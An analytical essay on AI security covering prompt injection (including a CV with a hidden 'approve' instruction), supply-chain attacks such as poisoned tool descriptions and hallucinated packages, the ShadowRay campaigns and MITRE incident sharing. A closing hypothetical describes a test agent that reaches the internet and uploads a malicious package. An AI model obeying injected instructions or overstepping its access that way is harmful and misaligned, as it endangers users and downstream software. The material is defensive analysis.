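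### The comparison with SQL injection

Conventional software also has flaws that take years to fix, so none of this is fatal to the claim that AI security is "cyber security all over again". A more serious objection is that prompt injection may have no real fix at all. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, makes this case in an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. (David C is the agency's technical director for platforms research.)

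SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In a SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a field on a web form, such as the name field. If the website carelessly passes it on, the database executes it, which can give the attacker all the data the database contains. This closely resembles prompt injection, because in both cases a system treats data as instructions. But websites can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never runs the input as a command.

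Current language models have no such boundary. In David C's example, a recruiter's tool asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The model receives everything as one run of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Nothing in that process inherently marks the recruiter's sentences as instructions and the candidate's as material to read. Developers can train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions or label the CV as data, and David C thinks such measures make attacks harder. Blocking known phrases is less effective because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. NIST agrees about the mechanism and says that current defenses don't fully protect against every technique.

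The objection bears on the history behind Liaghati's comparison. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites but few were protected. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults, and the attack is now rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches in AI applications, and Liaghati gives a very similar warning. But SQL injection declined because developers had a cure to adopt. A security team that expects a similar cure for prompt injection may buy a product that promises to "stop" it, and David C advises readers to beware of such products.

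The best reply on Liaghati's behalf is that fixing flaws has always been only part of security. Companies have no patch for employees who fall for scam emails, so they limit what each account can reach, watch for odd behavior, and try to make sure one stolen password doesn't expose everything.

David C similarly advises designers to use ordinary code outside a language model to limit what the model can do. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, after the security term "confused deputy", which means a program that someone with little authority can trick into using its greater authority on their behalf. One rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads material from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger has no right to a patient's records, so the clinic's assistant should have no access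 to them while it reads a stranger's email, however persuasive the email is. Monitoring also helps, since attackers will probably need to refine an injection, and their failed attempts can appear in the logs as failed tool calls.

The NIST taxonomy, like OWASP, advises designers to assume that some attacks will get through. One precaution it mentions is to divide the work among several models with different permissions. It also says that securing AI will require both defenses from adversarial machine learning and established cybersecurity practice, which is more or less Liaghati's position.

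I think the reply supports a narrower claim than "cyber security all over again" suggests, because it relies on security teams' habits for living with a weakness and gives up on removing it. It also makes the system less useful, since an assistant that loses its privileges whenever it reads outside mail can't do some of the work the clinic bought it for. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Liaghati insists that security experts are not telling people to avoid these systems, but by David C's reasoning they sometimes should.

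It also gives the clinic's red team a more useful test. Besides trying to hijack the assistant, the testers can assume that someone already has, give it hostile instructions directly, and see which records it can open and whom it can email. Most of what they find this way will be permission faults, which the clinic can patch.

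## Securing the AI supply chain and sharing incidents

The clinic can patch only the parts of its assistant that it controls. It rents the model, its developers took much of the surrounding code from public libraries, and the assistant runs on another company's computers. These outside parts make up the clinic's AI supply chain, and a flaw in any of them can leave the assistant vulnerable even if the clinic has carefully secured its own work.

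Liaghati's September 2025 talk was for people who work on this problem. According to NIST's *Software and Supply Chain Assurance Fall Forum 2025* (2025), she spoke at MITRE's offices in McLean, Virginia, at the end of a day that also covered federal purchasing rules and how to trace AI in software. NIST's short description of the talk mentions attacks on the systems that host AI, rather than the model, and attacks on generative AI that need no action from the user. These closely match ShadowRay and Morris II, the first two attacks in her 2024 slides with Baker, so she probably used those examples again.

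### From data to computing services

The supply chain starts with data. Some publishers of large image datasets distribute lists of web addresses instead of the pictures. In a "split-view" attack, which Liaghati and Baker list among the ATLAS cases added in 2024, an attacker buys an expired web domain from such a list and puts new content there. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets content its curators never checked. The defense is a provenance record, which lists each item's source and a digital fingerprint of the original that a swapped file won't match. The clinic's archive of old emails needs one too. The Atlantic Council (2025), a Washington think tank, warns policymakers against concentrating on one kind of AI data at a time, such as training data in 2017 and model weights now.

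Colter and colleagues report that researchers at HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside ResNet18, a free pretrained image recognition model, and that the ransomware ran automatically. A team can scan a downloaded model for hidden code before loading it. Scanning is much less useful against a model trained to misbehave, because its file may contain no foreign code.

Chatbots sometimes recommend code packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these invented names and wait for programmers to install it on a chatbot's recommendation. An AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software components in a system, can help. The list doesn't prove that any component is safe, but reviewers can use it to spot unfamiliar packages, and if a package later turns out to be malicious, the supplier can quickly find every product that contains it.

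An agent tool is a program that a model can call, such as one that looks up appointments. Somebody could publish a useful tool with hostile instructions in its description, which the model processes when selecting tools. The clinic can limit the damage with access control, for example by letting an appointment tool read the calendar but not patient records.

The last part of the supply chain is the computing services that store and run everything. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported finding over 8,000 container registries (online stores of packaged software) exposed to the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders add or replace files, and the registries held a total of 1,453 AI models. Requiring a login would stop most strangers from swapping a model. Logging, which Intel pressed for in MITRE's 2024 project, would help the owner find out who had swapped one.

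### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. The company Anyscale maintains it and counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users. Users send Ray code, and Ray runs it. In 2023 Ray didn't check who was sending the code, so anyone who could reach its dashboard over the network could run whatever they liked.

Three groups of security researchers reported this and four other flaws late that year. One group, Bishop Fox, classified this flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. Anyscale fixed the other four but not this one. It argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (Anyscale, 2023) that Ray is meant to run the code it receives, so users have to keep strangers out with firewalls and private networks. The company feared that a built-in login might do harm if users trusted it and neglected the firewall. But it acknowledged that reasonable people could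 disagree, and promised to add authentication later.

This position is coherent, and Ray was reasonably safe from strangers on a properly closed network, but users had to close the network themselves. Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, found that Ray's own deployment guide encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on every network connection.

The dispute also hid the problem from defenders. CVE, the public list of software flaws that MITRE runs for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included the flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. But the entry was tagged "disputed", which means only that the CVE program takes no position, and many scanners skip disputed entries. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, OSV, left the flaw out. A scanner looking for mistakes in Ray's code would probably have missed it too, because the code worked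 as its designers intended. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now covers the flaw and includes Anyscale's objection.

When Oligo published its findings in March 2024, attackers had been inside some systems for about seven months. They had mined cryptocurrency on the victims' expensive graphics processors and stolen password hashes. Oligo also found database logins, private keys to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Oligo says an intruder with a Hugging Face token could replace a company's published models and reach everyone who downloads them, though it does not report seeing this happen.

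Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. Both accounts can be true because Oligo was writing about organizations that ran the free version of Ray themselves.

Most of the controls that would have helped are old ones:

- A firewall, or a dashboard that listens only on a private address, would have kept most of the attackers out.
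- A login in front of the dashboard would have stopped strangers who got past the firewall.
- Fewer privileges, and no passwords or tokens in settings that any job can read, would have left an intruder with less to steal.
- Job logs and an alert for unexplained processor use could have shortened the seven months.

A bill of materials would have shown a company that it was running Ray, but not that Ray's dashboard was exposed to the internet. A model scanner would have found nothing, because the attackers did not need to alter the models.

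### What the billion dollars measures

In their December 2024 slides, Liaghati and Baker put ShadowRay's "estimated financial impact" at over $1 billion as of March 2024 and suggest that it had grown a lot since. Three months before the slides, Colter, Liaghati and colleagues had estimated that the hijacked machines and computing time cost users almost $1 billion.

Both figures seem to come from Oligo, which estimated that the machines and computing power that *might* have been compromised were worth almost $1 billion. Oligo also noted that renting one GPU machine from Amazon could cost as much as $858,480 a year. At that price, renting about 1,165 machines for a year would cost $1 billion. Later accounts reported the value of the hardware within the attackers' reach as a loss. Nobody seems to have published the victims' total losses. They could be far less than $1 billion if the attackers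 used only some of the machines, though Oligo's estimate also leaves out any harm from stolen data.

### The attacks that followed

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report for Oligo, describes a second campaign in which new attackers used the same opening in 2025. They used each hijacked system to search the internet for other open dashboards and infect them. They kept their processor use to about 60% to avoid notice and shut down rival miners. The style of the malicious code suggests that a language model wrote some of it. After GitLab removed the attackers' account, they moved to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them, they opened a new account within two hours.

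Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these servers were decoys, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already taken over.

Ray got a built-in login with version 2.52.0 in November 2025, but users had to switch it on. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, reported that the login was still off by default in August 2026, though Anyscale was working toward changing that. By then attackers were exploiting a separate flaw in older versions of Ray. If a developer running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious web page, the attacker could run commands on the laptop. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch the flaw. Upgrading Ray was enough to fix it.

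### A new threat or an ordinary lapse?

The first ShadowRay campaign was mostly an ordinary security lapse, in which somebody left a powerful service open to the internet and criminals found it. MITRE evidently sees the overlap with conventional security, since it lists the case in ATLAS and also in its conventional catalogue, as MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*. Liaghati and Baker call it an AI supply-chain attack, which is fair in that the weakness came with an outside component, Ray, though nobody tampered with Ray on its way to the victims.

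AI mainly changed how much attackers could gain and who was responsible for security. AI systems run on costly processors and keep models, data and keys to many other services in one place. The people who set them up are often data scientists, and Oligo found that the industry experts it spoke to had not heard of the flaw.

This makes ShadowRay good evidence for Liaghati's view that security teams should take charge of AI-enabled systems, since they already know how to close a port. ShadowRay and the thefts from LiteLLM gateways are little help in estimating how often attackers fool or poison models.

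### Why she wants organizations to share

The earliest break-in Oligo found dates from September 5, 2023, twelve weeks before the flaw appeared in CVE. A victim who noticed it and told others could have given every other Ray user most of the autumn to check their firewalls. This illustrates Liaghati's supply-chain argument for sharing incidents, which is that an attack on one user of a component can warn the others only if they hear about it. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), she said the goal was to give people data from beyond "an organization's single view" so they could decide which risks to deal with first.

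Her other argument, about shared reputation, is less straightforward. All hospitals gain when each learns from the others' mistakes, but a hospital that reports a leak risks its own reputation, while its competitors learn from the report without taking that risk. Each organization therefore has a reason to keep quiet and hope that others report. Liaghati's answer is to make reporting anonymous and easy.

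### How AI Incident Sharing works

MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing website in September 2024 and announced the scheme in October. Anyone can submit a report through a public form, which Liaghati says has few required fields so that more people will complete it. MITRE asks which AI components and users the incident affected, who the attacker was, and how the victim detected it. It records the answers in a format based on STIX, a standard for exchanging information about cyber threats, so that security software can process them.

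The reports go into a protected database under a data sharing agreement. MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the information with a group of trusted organizations. To encourage submissions, MITRE considers each reporter's organization for membership in that group. The slides include a mock-up of a dashboard for trends across incidents.

Anonymizing an incident report takes more than removing the victim's name. A report that a tax authority lost money to people who fooled its facial recognition would still identify the victim to anyone who follows the news. Reducing it to "an organization had a problem with an AI tool" would make it useless to others. The most instructive reports are often the most specific, so MITRE will sometimes have to choose between protecting the victim and informing everyone else.

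MITRE compares the scheme to CVE and to ASIAS, a database it runs for sharing aviation safety information. ASIAS is the closer comparison because it also pools sensitive information to prevent future harm. CVE is a public list of flaws, whereas AI Incident Sharing is a restricted collection of events. But aircraft record a lot of flight data automatically, while MITRE learns of an AI incident only if somebody notices it, recognizes it as an incident and reports it.

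MITRE doesn't seem to have published how many reports it has received, how many organizations can read them, or whether anyone has stopped an attack because of one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* still invites organizations to take part in AI Incident Sharing. Cunningham and Dotter left it out of their May 2026 review of the Center's AI work, but they reported that a new process for quickly analyzing major AI incidents had produced its first report.

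The AI Incident Database, a separate public project, has 6,173 reports, according to slides published by NIST. These cover many kinds of harm besides security, so the total is little help in estimating how many attacks MITRE should be hearing about.

Low participation wouldn't refute Liaghati's argument, since worry about reputation would be expected to discourage reporting. But it would suggest that anonymity and a short form are not enough. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues for combining voluntary reports with mandatory ones for certain incidents. The two serve different purposes, and NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice to an authority. Liaghati hasn't opposed a government role. She told IT Brew that MITRE was "excited" about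 a House bill that would have NIST add AI vulnerabilities to its national database and study voluntary reporting.

She has also worked on how to respond in the hours after an incident. On Resilient Cyber, she discussed tabletop exercises where CISA and industry leaders talked through imagined AI security incidents. The published summary connects the exercises with the need for playbooks on sharing information and responding, but it doesn't list individual lessons. With a playbook, the clinic would decide in advance who can switch off the assistant, who calls the model's supplier, and what it may tell MITRE without exposing patients.

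### Fitting AI into the lists of flaws

Incident reports describe events, but defenders also need to track the flaws behind them. For this they mostly use CVE, a list of individual flaws in particular products, and its companion CWE, a list of types of flaw.

Liaghati and Baker describe working groups that were adapting both lists to AI in 2024. The CVE group was clarifying which AI problems belong on its list. CWE gained a new type, CWE-1426, for software that fails to check the output of generative AI before using it. This type fits MathGPT, which ran whatever code the model wrote. The CWE team also added prompt injection as an example under an existing type, command injection.

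That second choice fits less well. The full name of the command injection type refers to neutralizing "special elements" in a command, such as a punctuation mark that ends one instruction and starts another. Prompt injection can use any ordinary sentence, so there are no such marks to neutralize. A developer who finds prompt injection listed under command injection may look for the kind of cure that David C warns doesn't exist.

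CVE suits flaws in AI models poorly because an entry is most useful when it names a product, the affected versions and a version that fixes the problem. A dangerous answer about medication, for example, has no line of code to correct. The supplier of a rented model may change it without giving customers a version number to check, and a susceptibility to prompt injection that every language model shares is hard to attribute to one product. Flaws in the software around a model fit much better. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, for example, classifies Ray's disabled login under an existing CWE type for insecure defaults.

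MITRE's AI Risk Database is an attempt to fill the gap for models. It was inspired by VirusTotal, a website that checks a suspicious file with dozens of antivirus scanners at once. The plan in 2024 was for testers to examine a model with Dioptra, a free NIST test platform, and submit the results so that others could repeat the tests. In 2025 Sundar announced further work on such reproducible reports, which would be more useful than a bare claim that a model is unsafe. But a service like this can miss threats. When Oligo submitted a script from the first ShadowRay campaign to VirusTotal, none of the site's 59 scanners flagged it.

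### Incidents without an attacker

ATLAS covers only deliberate attacks, but an AI-enabled system could also do damage that nobody intended. Suppose a company tests an AI agent's hacking ability in what the testers believe is a sealed simulation, but a setup mistake has left the agent connected to the internet. While trying to complete its task, the agent uploads a malicious package to a public software library.

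To a company that installed the package, this would look like any other supply-chain attack, and it would respond accordingly. MITRE's catalogues probably have labels for the individual steps, but they lack a good category for the cause. In this hypothetical case, no outsider poisoned the model or hijacked it with a prompt, and the testers meant no harm. A team that began its threat model by asking who might attack its AI could easily overlook attacks by the AI itself.

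Ordinary controls would still help, because the missing barrier is a closed network, as it was with Ray. A closed network would contain a reckless agent but wouldn't explain why its model behaves that way. Finding that out is a job for the people who train the model, and security teams have no established practice for it.

AI Incident Sharing is broader than ATLAS in that MITRE designed it for "attacks or accidents". An organization could therefore report damage caused by its own AI, even if there was no attacker. The comparison with aviation fits such cases better than the one with CVE, because aviation reporting is meant to find hazards whether or not anyone intended harm.
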